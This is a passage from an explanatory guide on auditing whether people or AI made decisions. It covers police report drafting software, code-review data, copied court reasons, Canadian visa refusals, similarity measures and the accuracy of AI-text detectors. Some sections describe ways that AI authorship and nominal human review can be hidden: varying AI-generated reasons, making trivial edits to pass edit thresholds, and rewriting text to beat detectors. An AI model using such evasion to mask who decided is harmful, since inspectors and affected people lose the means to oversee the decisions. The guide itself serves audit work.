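All of this depends on someone keeping the draft. Axon, the maker of Tasers and police body cameras, sells Draft One, which writes police reports from body camera audio. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, and then types his name under a statement that he has reviewed it in detail. A police report is an account of events, not a decision like the council's, but a court may need to know which parts the officer wrote and which the AI wrote.

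The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, examined police records and Axon's manuals and found that Draft One did not save its first draft or any later version. The officer copied the text into his report, and the draft disappeared when he closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what he had changed.

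Some police forces could not list the reports that Draft One had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the disclosure's wording. Axon told one Colorado force about a bug that had, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

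Axon had more information than its customers. In the Colorado case, it tracked internally which reports officers had drafted with Draft One, and exported the list when the force asked for help. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) also describes a programme in which its own language model compares drafts with submitted reports and keeps summaries of the edits, with personal details removed, for up to seven years. Those summaries might not be traceable to a particular officer, but an inspector should ask the supplier as well as the organisation that uses the software.

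In October 2025 California passed SB 524, which requires police to disclose the use of AI in a report and to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report (AGORA, *California SB 524*). They must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings it drew on. The law doesn't require them to keep drafts between the first one and the final report.

While the bill was still under debate, EFF had pointed out that Draft One could not comply with it. Axon then scheduled a December 2025 release for an option to keep original drafts. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the option is off unless a police force turns it on, and it saves only the draft from before the officer began editing. An inspector in a force that uses it can compare the first draft with the signed report, but cannot see when the officer made each change.

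The comparison may also make the officer's work look like the AI's. Before Draft One writes anything, the officer can dictate or type extra details for it to include. Axon doesn't store these details, but its audit trail shows whether the officer supplied any. If he dictated the most important observation in the report, it will appear in the saved draft as if the AI had produced it, and an inspector who looked only for edits would conclude that the officer added nothing.

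Other settings make it easy to produce edits that mean little. A police force can require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of a draft's words before they submit it. Deleted words count as changes, and so do words that the officer merely moves. With a 400-word draft and a 10% threshold, he could comply by moving one 40-word paragraph from the middle to the end. An inspector should therefore ask which settings were in force, since a minimum requirement makes an edited report much weaker evidence that the officer read it. (Axon can also insert absurd sentences that the officer has to remove, a form of planted error.)

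According to the guide, a new type of user account can by default use Draft One on a recording's transcript but cannot play the recording, a setting that an inspector might miss. An officer who was at the scene can rely on his memory, but someone who was not there could check the draft only against the transcript. Before asking why an approver in any office did not open a source, an inspector can check whether her account had permission to open it.

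### Code review

Software companies keep much fuller records than police forces or councils. A programmer who wants to change shared code usually submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that a colleague can examine before it takes effect. The system stores each version, comment and approval with a name and a time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used such records to follow 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

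| Share of all pull requests | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These figures cover changes written by people as well as by AI. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-labelled ones were no less likely to get a human review. The company was producing about three times as many changes with only one and a half times as many reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

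An approval without comment is not always a nominal sign-off, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong may have nothing to say. Reviewers at this company already approved about half of all changes without comment before AI wrote many of them. The trend over time is more informative. When people approve twice as many changes but comment on no more than before, either far more of the changes are faultless or reviewers are examining each one less closely. The second seems more likely, because the median change also nearly doubled in length.

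The company did not undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, and He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden fall in quality. That is reassuring about the code, but it doesn't show that people were still deciding, because a good AI reviewer could produce the same result. The company was also unusually keen on AI and gave developers unlimited use of the tools, so its figures may not be typical.

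Public code projects show even less human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had been reviewed only by AI agents, and 16% had a recorded review that involved a person. Duma and colleagues warn that a maintainer may inspect a change without leaving a comment, so 16% is a minimum for human involvement.

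Some of the low review rates come from a small number of very active people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public AI research projects, changes made with AI were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review than other changes. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Among people who run fleets of AI agents, the share of changes that another person reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. An inspector who looks only at an organisation's average could miss a few people whose agents produce much of the work and whose changes hardly anyone else sees.

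The content of a review matters more than its existence. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code, whereas He and colleagues found no difference. A count of rounds doesn't show what the reviewer considered. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) criticizes studies based on such records for offering little insight into how individual reviewers judge a change. An inspector can read the comments, though. "Looks good" could come from anyone, but a reviewer who writes that a change will delete customers' old invoices, and gets the AI to keep them, has affected the outcome even if she approves the next version without comment.

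## Identical and near-identical reasons

A council that refuses a hardship grant normally has to tell the tenant why. If fifty tenants receive the same paragraph, perhaps nobody considered their cases individually. An inspector can easily measure this repetition across thousands of letters, but it is harder to interpret, because people were copying reasons long before they could copy them from an AI.

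### Measuring repetition

The usual method cuts each text into overlapping sequences of a few words and works out what share of them two texts have in common. Suppose the council sent these reasons to three tenants:

- A: "Refused because the applicant has undeclared savings of £9,000."
- B: "Refused because the applicant has undeclared savings of £4,000."
- C: "We cannot pay this grant, as the tenant did not tell us about £9,000 in savings."

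In three-word sequences, A begins "refused because the", "because the applicant", "the applicant has", and has seven in all. B also has seven, and only the last differs. The *Jaccard similarity* is the number of sequences that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one:

J(A, B) = 6 / (7 + 7 − 6) = 0.75

A score of 1 means the two texts contain the same sequences, and 0 means they share none. The same pair would score 0.67 with five-word sequences, so the inspector should choose the sequence length in advance and keep to it.

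This measure suits texts of similar length. If a 500-word letter contains all of a 100-word AI rationale, the score is only about 0.2, because most of the letter is other text. The inspector can detect this copying by dividing the number of shared sequences by the number in the rationale alone, which gives a score of 1 in this example.

A and C give the same reason but score 0 because they share no three-word sequence. To catch rewording, the inspector can use an *embedding model*, software that turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common score, cosine similarity, compares the directions of two lists, and A and C should score high on it. But "the £9,000 was a loan" and "the £9,000 was not a loan" may also score high, because they share a subject and nearly all their words. The inspector still has to read the letters, but she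 can use either score to choose which ones to read side by side.

### Copying in death penalty cases

In Texas, a prisoner sentenced to death can ask a state judge to examine whether the trial was fair, and prosecutors can propose findings of fact for the judge to adopt. Steiker, Marcus and Posel (2018), in *The Problem of Rubber Stamping in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, examined 191 such cases from Harris County, which includes Houston. Prosecutors had proposed more than 21,000 findings and legal conclusions, and the judges adopted about 95% of them word for word. The researchers inferred that the judges were not finding the facts independently, and argued that federal courts, which normally defer to state courts' findings, should not defer to these.

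The adoption rate alone doesn't prove that the prosecution decided the cases, because a judge who had already decided in its favor might sign its draft of the reasons to save time. But there were about 110 proposals per case, and the facts were in dispute, so a judge who checked every proposal would probably have found something to change in most cases.

The Death Penalty Information Center describes similar copying in other cases. In another Texas case, the judge changed only the signature line of the prosecution's document and did not let the prisoner's lawyers propose findings or respond. In Alabama, state courts adopted an 89-page order one business day after the attorney general's office submitted it, and left the word "proposed" in the title. The leftover word suggests that nobody edited even the first line. The timing is weaker evidence, because a judge could read 89 pages in about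 two hours, assuming 300 words a page.

No AI wrote any of these documents, so heavy copying is not in itself a sign that an AI decided.

### When courts accept copied reasons

American appeal courts dislike judges copying the winning side's draft findings, but they tolerate it. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a woman had sued a city for denying her a job because of her sex. After the trial, the judge issued a short memorandum giving his finding and his reasons, and only then asked her lawyer to draft fuller findings. The U.S. Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt a winner's draft word for word, but held that the findings still count as the judge's own and that an appeal court may reverse them only if they are clearly wrong. That deference is also the best argument against copying, because an appeal court that has to accept a trial judge's findings in nearly all cases needs them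 to be what the judge really concluded. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, condemned "mechanical adoption" for this reason in *Schwerman Trucking Co. v. Gartland Steamship Company*.

The memorandum in *Anderson* is the useful document for an inspector because it shows that the judge had reached a conclusion, with reasons, before anybody drafted the text. A council manager could leave the same evidence by typing two lines about the tenant's savings before asking the AI for a letter.

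Canada's leading case involved even more copying. A judge in British Columbia awarded $4 million to a mother and son who had sued a hospital and its staff for negligence. He took 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons (87%) almost word for word from the plaintiffs' written arguments without saying so, and wrote only 40 entirely in his own words, according to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013). Two of the three appeal judges thought a reasonable observer could not believe he had reached his own conclusions. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed in 2013. It held that wholesale copying is not good practice, but that a court should set a judgment aside only if a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not put his mind to the issues. This judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' main arguments, which is hard to do without considering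 them.

Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin also gave workload as a reason for tolerating copying, writing that "Judges are busy" (quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Licence to copy?*). A heavy workload might lead a careful judge to copy, but it also makes it more likely that a judge copied without reading. Courts can overlook this because they presume that judges do their job. An inspector checking compliance with an agreement would have no reason to presume the same.

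### Ready-made reasons for refusing visas

Immigration offices refuse far more people than any court does, and they often use standard wording. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, developed a tool called Chinook in 2018 to cope with growing numbers of temporary visa applications. Chinook runs on Excel, displays applicants' details in columns, and offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt. IRCC's *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) denies that Chinook uses AI. According to the law blog Meurrens on Immigration, an on-screen message tells officers to write an individual note if the generated notes do not reflect their reasons.

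In *Ilyas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), the Federal Court reviewed an officer's refusal to let a man from Pakistan visit Canada to explore opening an education business. The officer explained the refusal in four sentences that could be pasted into any business visitor's file. The most specific was that his business purpose was "insufficiently substantiated". Ilyas pointed out that three entries in his file had the same time, 4:47:48 pm, and argued that Chinook had probably decided alone. Justice Darren Thorne found no evidence for this and noted that the file listed an officer's identification number. He accepted that standard wording is not an error in itself, but set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained what was wrong with Ilyas's letter and financial documents.

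Thorne was right not to infer much from the identical times, which may show only when the software saved the entries. The identification number is also weak evidence because, like a signature, it shows little about who considered the case. The ruling establishes that the reasons were inadequate but leaves open who made the decision, a question that did not need to be settled.

According to CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, the court in an earlier case, *Haghshenas* (2023), called the use of AI "irrelevant" partly because an officer had made the decision. That may be a fair way to judge whether a refusal was reasonable, but an inspector could not reason like this, because she is trying to find out whether an officer made the decision.

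Nobody seems to have measured how often officers use the same reasons. *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (2025), a paper by immigration lawyers, contends that boilerplate refusals are common, but lawyers mostly see refusals that someone wants to challenge. Measuring this should now be possible because IRCC includes the officer's notes with refusal letters (*Explaining application refusals*, 2025). A researcher could collect a few thousand sets of notes and compare them using the methods above.

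### Innocent repetition

Officials are supposed to treat like cases alike, so forty tenants over the same savings limit should ideally get identical explanations. Some wording is compulsory, such as a paragraph about the right to appeal, and lawyers often insist on a template because a court has already approved it. Two people's statements can also match because one lawyer drafted both. In *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024), the Federal Court gave this as a possible explanation for the similarity between two visa officers' affidavits.

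Compulsory wording alone can produce high similarity scores. Suppose every refusal letter has 400 words, including the same 300-word block. Two letters with nothing else in common would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.6. The inspector should therefore remove the standard passages before comparing letters. She should also measure the similarity of letters that the same office sent before it had an AI. If those were just as repetitive, the repetition comes from the office's habits rather than the AI.

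She can then read both files for each of the most similar pairs, looking for a relevant difference. Suppose two tenants were both refused for "undeclared savings". One had £9,000 in a savings account, and the other had £9,000 that his sister had lent him and a letter from her saying so. The reason is a good one in the first case, but in the second somebody should have dealt with the letter before refusing him. One such pair could be a mistake. If the council's letters regularly give the same reason whether or not the file contradicts it, the approvers are probably not reading the files.

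### Reasons that do not fit the file

*Mehrara* is an example of a mismatch between an officer's reasons and an applicant's evidence. An Iranian woman applied to study management in Canada. She explained in her study plan that the pandemic had halted her production company and that she needed new skills to build another. The officer, using Chinook, wrote that it was unclear why she would study when she was self-employed and had a business to maintain. Justice Michael Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why she preferred this conclusion to the applicant's detailed evidence.

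Reasons are worse when they contain facts that are not in the file. In February 2026 IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, saying that her duties did not match the work experience she claimed. The duties in the letter included "wiring and assembling control circuits", according to a Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. A disclaimer said that generative AI had supported the processing, an officer had verified all generated content, and the AI had neither made nor recommended the decision.

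Adé's lawyer thinks the AI invented the duties. Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, describes the error as a completely different occupation code from the one on her application, which could also result from a mix-up between files. An inspector could search other applicants' files for the same duties. If an electrician's file contains them, a person or a system confused two applicants, and if no file does, the AI probably made them up. Either way, the disclaimer's claim that an officer compared the letter with the file is hard to believe.

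Jagannathan reports in *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that IRCC says officers may not use generative AI when they decide an application. Alota reports in *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada's immigration fraud battle* that IRCC has also confirmed it uses AI to generate summaries for officers. Both statements can be true, since an officer might write every word of a refusal herself and still base it on a false fact from an AI summary.

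A false reference in a decision is stronger evidence that nobody checked the reference than that an AI made the decision, because people sometimes misremember a case or copy a wrong reference from an old document. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports a Canadian ruling that such an error undermined a decision to remove a man's refugee status.

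### Why varied reasons no longer prove much

Repetition used to be revealing because copying took less effort than writing. A manager who wrote fifty different, detailed explanations had almost certainly thought about fifty cases. A language model can now write that many in minutes. The council could instruct its AI to word every refusal differently and mention two details from each application. The letters would then have similarity scores close to 0 and fit their files well, even if the manager had opened none of the files.

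This also weakens a test that courts rely on. In *Mehrara*, Battista wrote that a court can establish whether the decision-maker considered the relevant evidence just by checking whether the reasons analyse it. That was sensible when the decision-maker had to write the analysis or at least pick it from a menu. If an AI writes it, a careful discussion of the sister's letter shows only that the AI processed the letter.

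Identical reasons for different facts still count against an approver, but varied and specific reasons now count very little in her favour. An office that wants to look diligent can easily vary its reasons, so an inspector should expect fewer identical letters over time, whether or not people are making more of the decisions.

### What the reasons add to the AI's material

A language model cannot reliably supply a true fact about a tenant if it was never given that fact. The inspector can therefore list the facts that the final reasons depend on and trace where each one came from.

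| Where the inspector finds the fact | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| In the AI's output | Nothing either way, since the approver may have checked it or just passed it on |
| In the documents the AI received, but not in its output | Somebody probably went back to the file, though a second AI tool could have done so |
| Only outside the AI's material, for example in a record of a phone call | A person probably found it |
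| Nowhere | Somebody or something invented it or took it from the wrong file, and nobody checked |

Suppose the manager's letter says she phoned the sister, who said she had given the tenant the money as a gift. The AI had only the application, the statements and the sister's letter, and the council's phone records show a nine-minute call to the sister that morning. This is very good evidence that the manager considered the case, even if the AI wrote every sentence of the letter from her notes. But the new fact has to bear on the outcome. If she had added only that the sister was pleasant on the phone, the refusal would still rest on the AI's reasons.

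A single case in which the approver adds nothing proves little, as with a single unedited letter. An inspector learns more from a long series. If a manager handles 300 difficult cases in a year, many with contradictory documents, and never adds a fact or argument that the AI had not supplied, she probably wasn't looking for any. Requiring an addition in every letter would make this evidence unreliable, just as requiring a minimum number of edits does.

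Records that would show what an approver added may not be kept for long. IRCC deleted all of Chinook's material every day, including officers' *working notes*, the reminders they type while reading a file. Battista thought the deletion "may not reflect best practice", but he did not need the notes, because a court reviewing a refusal judges the reasons the officer gave, and her earlier thoughts matter little. But an inspector trying to establish who decided would learn more from a note such as "ask sister about the £9,000", saved before the AI drafted anything, than from the finished letter.

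## Detecting AI-written text

If the council kept the AI's draft of a refusal letter, an inspector can find out who wrote the words by comparing the draft with the signed version. But often nobody kept the draft, or the manager says she wrote the letter herself and there was no draft, so the inspector has only the finished text. A *detector* is software that classifies a text as human-written or AI-written. The best detectors are now very accurate on long, unedited English prose, but they are less reliable on the short, formulaic and partly edited text common in office files.

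### How the methods work

The oldest approach measures how predictable the words are. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words before it, and an AI writing a letter mostly picks words with a high probability. A statistical detector runs the finished text through a language model and looks up how probable each word was. The usual summary is *perplexity*, which for n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is:

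perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.8, as if the writer had been choosing between roughly three equally likely words each time. If the last word instead has a probability of 0.002, the perplexity rises to about 9.5. Low perplexity suggests that an AI wrote the text. The commercial detector GPTZero also uses *burstiness*, which is how much the predictability of the words varies through a text, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tested three detectors in 2026. This approach can mistake an officer's routine writing for AI text, because stock sentences such as "We regret to inform you that your application has been unsuccessful" are also highly predictable.

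A trained classifier, such as the commercial detector Pangram, learns from examples to distinguish human text from AI text. Pangram's developers pair each human text with an AI text written to match it, so that the classifier cannot succeed just by learning which topics people write about. Emi and Spero introduced this procedure in their *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024). The developers also look for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and use them in further training.

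Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a text counts as AI-written. That choice can matter more than which detector is used. In *Who Writes What* (2025), a statistical detector called Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 23% of human texts at a cut-off of 0.5, but only 1.7% at 0.95. An inspector who is told that a memo "scored 0.7" learns very little unless she also knows the error rates at that score.

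A newer option, which worked badly until recently, is to ask a general-purpose chatbot. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave the same prompt to 72 models and found that accuracy at recognising AI prose rose from 55% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Unlike most detectors, a chatbot can also quote passages to support its verdict, but its explanations are not always reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date before 2022, yet the dates had little effect on its verdicts. When the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, the verdicts changed no more than when they reran the same prompt.

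A watermark has to be added by the AI's developer while the model is writing. The best-known example, Google's SynthID-Text, uses a secret key to favour some words over others that would do about equally well. Readers don't notice, but software with the key can check whether the favoured words appear more often than expected by chance. A clear watermark is good evidence that a particular company's model produced the text. Not finding one is almost no evidence that a person wrote it, because many models don't add watermarks, rewriting weakens them, and a short refusal in standard wording has few places where the word choice could vary.

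Readers can sometimes spot AI-written text without software. A letter may still contain a sentence that the chatbot addressed to its user ("Here is a firmer version of your letter") or a blank such as "[tenant's name]". Web links copied from ChatGPT have often carried a tag that names ChatGPT as their source, but the tag shows only that somebody got the link from a chatbot, perhaps while researching a letter she then wrote herself. Unfilled blanks and citations of cases that do not exist are also limited evidence, because people make these mistakes too. A sentence addressed to the chatbot's user is much better evidence. Unlike a detector's score, it also helps show whether anyone read the letter, since an approver who reached that sentence would almost certainly have deleted it.

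### Accuracy on long, unedited text

Early detectors deserved their bad reputation. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it that July for low accuracy. A paper that tested 14 tools the same year concluded that they were "neither accurate nor reliable", according to a later article about Pangram on the news site Indicator. These results are still widely quoted, but hardly anyone would choose those tools now.

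In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested newer tools on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, taken from news, blogs, two kinds of customer review, novels and résumés. They had four AI models each write a counterpart to every passage. Epoch AI used 495 human passages of about 500 words by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022, and 297 AI passages on similar subjects. Desai and colleagues pooled 36,427 documents from 24 public collections.

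| Detector | Test | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Jabarian and Imas | 0% | 97–99% |
| GPTZero | Jabarian and Imas | 0.7% | 97% to nearly 100% |
| Originality.ai | Jabarian and Imas | 0.1% | 63–97% |
| Pangram | Epoch AI | 0% | 100% |
| GPTZero | Epoch AI | 0% | 99% |
| Originality.ai | Epoch AI | 4% | nearly 100% |
| Pangram | Desai and colleagues | 0% | 97% |
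| Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model | Desai and colleagues | 0.01% | 97% |

The ranges for Jabarian and Imas cover the four AI models at a cut-off of 0.5. The false positive rates in the last two rows come from the 9,687 English documents that Desai and colleagues were confident that people had written.

A detector with a measured error rate of 0% on n independent texts could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as about 3/n. For Epoch AI's 495 passages, that limit is 0.6%, and probably a little higher, because each author supplied five passages and a detector that misjudges one passage may misjudge others by the same author. For the 9,687 documents in the largest test, the limit is about 0.03%. A Pangram employee coauthored that test, but Epoch AI and Jabarian and Imas, who report no conflict of interest, also found Pangram's false positives to be very rare.

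Statistical detectors do worse than trained ones. *MELD* (2026), a paper by rivals of Binoculars' developers, compared detectors at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. Binoculars, one of the better free statistical detectors, caught about 70% of AI texts, while GPTZero caught 96%. An inspector who may not send tenants' letters to an outside company needs a detector that runs on her own computer. She can now use ProseLens, a free trained classifier that Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues released in *IdeaLens* (2026). It caught 99% of AI documents and wrongly flagged 0.7% of human ones.

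Desai and colleagues also tried to identify which company's model had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. If the council's only approved assistant runs on a Google model but the manager's letters look like OpenAI's, she may be using a chatbot on her own phone. However, Opus 5.5 was right about only 20% of texts from eight smaller developers, and it attributed nearly everything written by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Anthropic's Claude.

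### Human readers

People who often use AI for writing or editing can also detect AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired five such people. Each judged the same 300 articles, half of them AI-written, without training or feedback. Their majority vote was wrong about one article, which was AI-written. They noticed overused words such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

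Individual readers were much less dependable than the group. One caught 97% of the AI articles and another only 59%, and they wrongly flagged between 1% and 12% of the human articles. Four people who seldom or never used AI for writing did little better than chance. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. So if a tenant's adviser or a colleague tells the inspector that a letter "sounds like ChatGPT", that is almost no evidence unless the person has a record of being right.

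Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 an article. At that price, having five readers check each of 10,000 memos would cost $100,000, so an inspector would do better to use a panel only for a few disputed documents. All the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and readers familiar with journalism may not know how housing office staff write.

### Short, formal and second-language writing

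None of these tests used refusal letters or internal memos. The closest text to office prose in Jabarian and Imas's test was a set of 192 résumés, and all three commercial detectors made almost no mistakes on them. That is encouraging, but résumés are full of personal details that a standard refusal letter lacks.

Detectors have mistaken formal human writing for AI-written text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reviews studies from 2023 in which detectors were particularly likely to flag literature reviews, presumably because of their formulaic style, and wrongly flagged up to 8% of human manuscripts for some types of medical journal. It is harder to tell how often this still happens. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged 9% to 15% of abstracts published between 2023 and 2025, but some of the researchers who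 wrote them had probably used AI.

Much of the text in office letters comes from a template. If a lawyer once used AI to improve the template's paragraph about appeals, a detector may flag that paragraph in every letter the council sends. An inspector should remove standard passages before she runs a detector, as she would before comparing letters for repetition. This may leave only a sentence or two to test.

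Short texts are hard for any method to classify. In Jabarian and Imas's separate test of passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews and GPTZero's reached 3.3%, while Originality.ai returned no score for some passages. *SnapJudge* (2026), which studies scientific text, reports that its own detectors still caught more than 88% of AI prose passages shorter than 100 words, but that Pangram's performance depended much more on length. Below some length, even a better detector cannot help. A manager and an AI might both write "Refused because the applicant has undeclared savings of £9,000", and nothing in those nine words would show which of them wrote it.

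The best-known evidence on people who write in a second language is from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written on average, and that this fell to 11.6% after an AI had revised them. Simple vocabulary is predictable, so the original essays had low perplexity scores, which counted against their writers.

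Newer trained classifiers seem to have reduced this bias. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that a recent version of Pangram has a lower false positive rate on non-native English, but gives no separate figure for that writing. An office with many staff who write in a second language should therefore not rely on the general error rate. Detectors also need separate tests for other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one freely available detector flagged 81% of human passages in Kazakh and ranked human text as more AI-like than AI text.

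An inspector can address all these doubts by running the detector on the office's own letters from before November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. People almost certainly wrote those letters, so any flags are errors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) did this with old university applications and confirmed that plain "AI" verdicts from Pangram and GPTZero were rarely wrong. Both detectors made many more errors when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use. With old letters from each member of staff, an inspector could also check whether the detector wrongly flags a particular writer more often than others.

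### Edited and rewritten text

Most people who use AI at work write something themselves and ask the AI to correct or improve it, rather than asking it for a whole letter. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of mixed text. In one, a person writes the first paragraph and an AI writes the second, so each sentence has a single author. In the other, an AI rephrases what a person wrote, so every sentence contains the person's ideas in the AI's words and can't be properly attributed to either one alone.

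Older detectors treated slight polishing much like full AI authorship. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had an AI model make extremely minor edits to human texts. Pangram then flagged 43% of them and GPTZero flagged 65%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* shows that the problem persists, with Pangram flagging between 64% and 80% of human abstracts after light AI editing and GPTZero flagging between 38% and 49%.

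EditLens, which Pangram's own staff developed with a university researcher, instead estimates how much an AI changed a text. The team had AI models edit human texts using 303 different instructions, and measured how far each result had moved from the original in wording and meaning. They then trained a model to predict that distance from the edited text alone. It sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for GPTZero and 73% for the version of Pangram then on sale. The team also tested it on emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, which are closer to an inspector's material than anything else in these studies. The model had not seen this type of writing in training, but its score on a combined measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1, fell only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87.

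In 89% of cases, EditLens also gave AI text a lower score after a person had edited it. A manager can therefore lower the score of an AI-written letter either by revising it thoroughly or by rearranging a few phrases without thinking about the tenant, and a reader cannot tell from the score alone which the manager did.

An inspector must define "AI-written" before she uses any of these figures. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that false positive rates depend heavily on the definition, and recommends testing detectors for the particular use. Some of the lightest edits in Desai and colleagues' collection changed only about 2% of the words, but the results still count as AI prose. Corrected spelling doesn't show who made a decision, so she should set a high cut-off for calling text AI-written and treat "mixed" verdicts as inconclusive.

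Rewriting an AI's text makes it harder to detect, but how much harder varies greatly between studies. In Jabarian and Imas's test, GPTZero missed about half or more of the AI passages after a commercial tool rewrote them, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Russell and colleagues found that Pangram caught 90% of articles that an AI had rewritten to sound human, GPTZero 47% and Binoculars 7%, while their five readers together caught all of them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that detectors caught fewer than 4% after rewriting. The studies used different tools on different kinds of text, and their figures will date quickly as detectors and rewriting tools improve. Even without a rewriting tool, AI passages that imitated a particular author escaped the three detectors in Epoch AI's test 10% to 18% of the time, and 24% to 29% in scientific writing.

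This creates an unfair asymmetry, which *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* also points out. A detector may flag the text of an official who openly uses AI to fix her grammar, while an official who wants to hide an AI's work can usually evade detection. A "human" verdict is therefore weak evidence when the organisation stands to gain from it, for example because it has signed an agreement that limits delegation to AI.

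### What a flag on one memo means

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written memos and has a *false positive rate* of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one human-written memo in a hundred. The probability that a flagged memo is AI-written also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all memos that are AI-written, so it is not necessarily 99%.

If a detector flags 90% of AI-written memos and 1% of human-written ones, its flags are less reliable in archives with fewer AI-written memos. In an archive of 10,000 memos, 20% of them AI-written, it flags 1,800 AI-written memos and 80 human-written ones, so about 96% of its flags are correct. In an archive of the same size where only 2% are AI-written, it flags 180 AI-written memos and 98 human-written ones, so about 65% are correct. An inspector who accused the author of every flagged memo in the second archive would be wrong about one time in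 three.

The false positive rate also has a large effect on the share of flags that are right. The table shows this share for a detector that catches 90% of AI memos.

| False positive rate | If 20% of memos are AI-written | If 2% of memos are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 95% |
| 1% | 96% | 65% |
| 9% | 71% | 17% |

Emi and Spero made the same argument in 2024 against a competing detector, whose false positive rate they had measured at just over 9%. Most of its flags would be wrong, they argued, because people had written most documents. On long, unedited English text, the best detectors now seem to belong in the top row or above it, where base rates hardly matter. On a short note that somebody ran through a grammar tool, a detector may belong in the bottom row or well below it. The inspector can't learn the right row from the manufacturer's advertising, which is another reason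 to test the detector on old letters.

A second detector adds limited evidence because detectors tend to make the same mistakes. The seven detectors in the 2023 study of non-native speakers unanimously but wrongly flagged 18 of the 91 essays. If they had erred independently, each at the average rate of 61.3%, they would have unanimously flagged about three. Likewise, a detector may flag thirty letters from one manager because it misclassifies her style, so the thirty flags are not separate pieces of evidence.

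### Estimating the share in a whole archive

An inspector can often say with confidence that about a fifth of an office's memos are AI-written while being unable to prove it of any particular memo. The flags in an archive come from two sources, AI-written memos that the detector caught and human ones that it wrongly flagged:

flagged = share × detection rate + (1 − share) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives the share of memos that are AI-written:

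share = (flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

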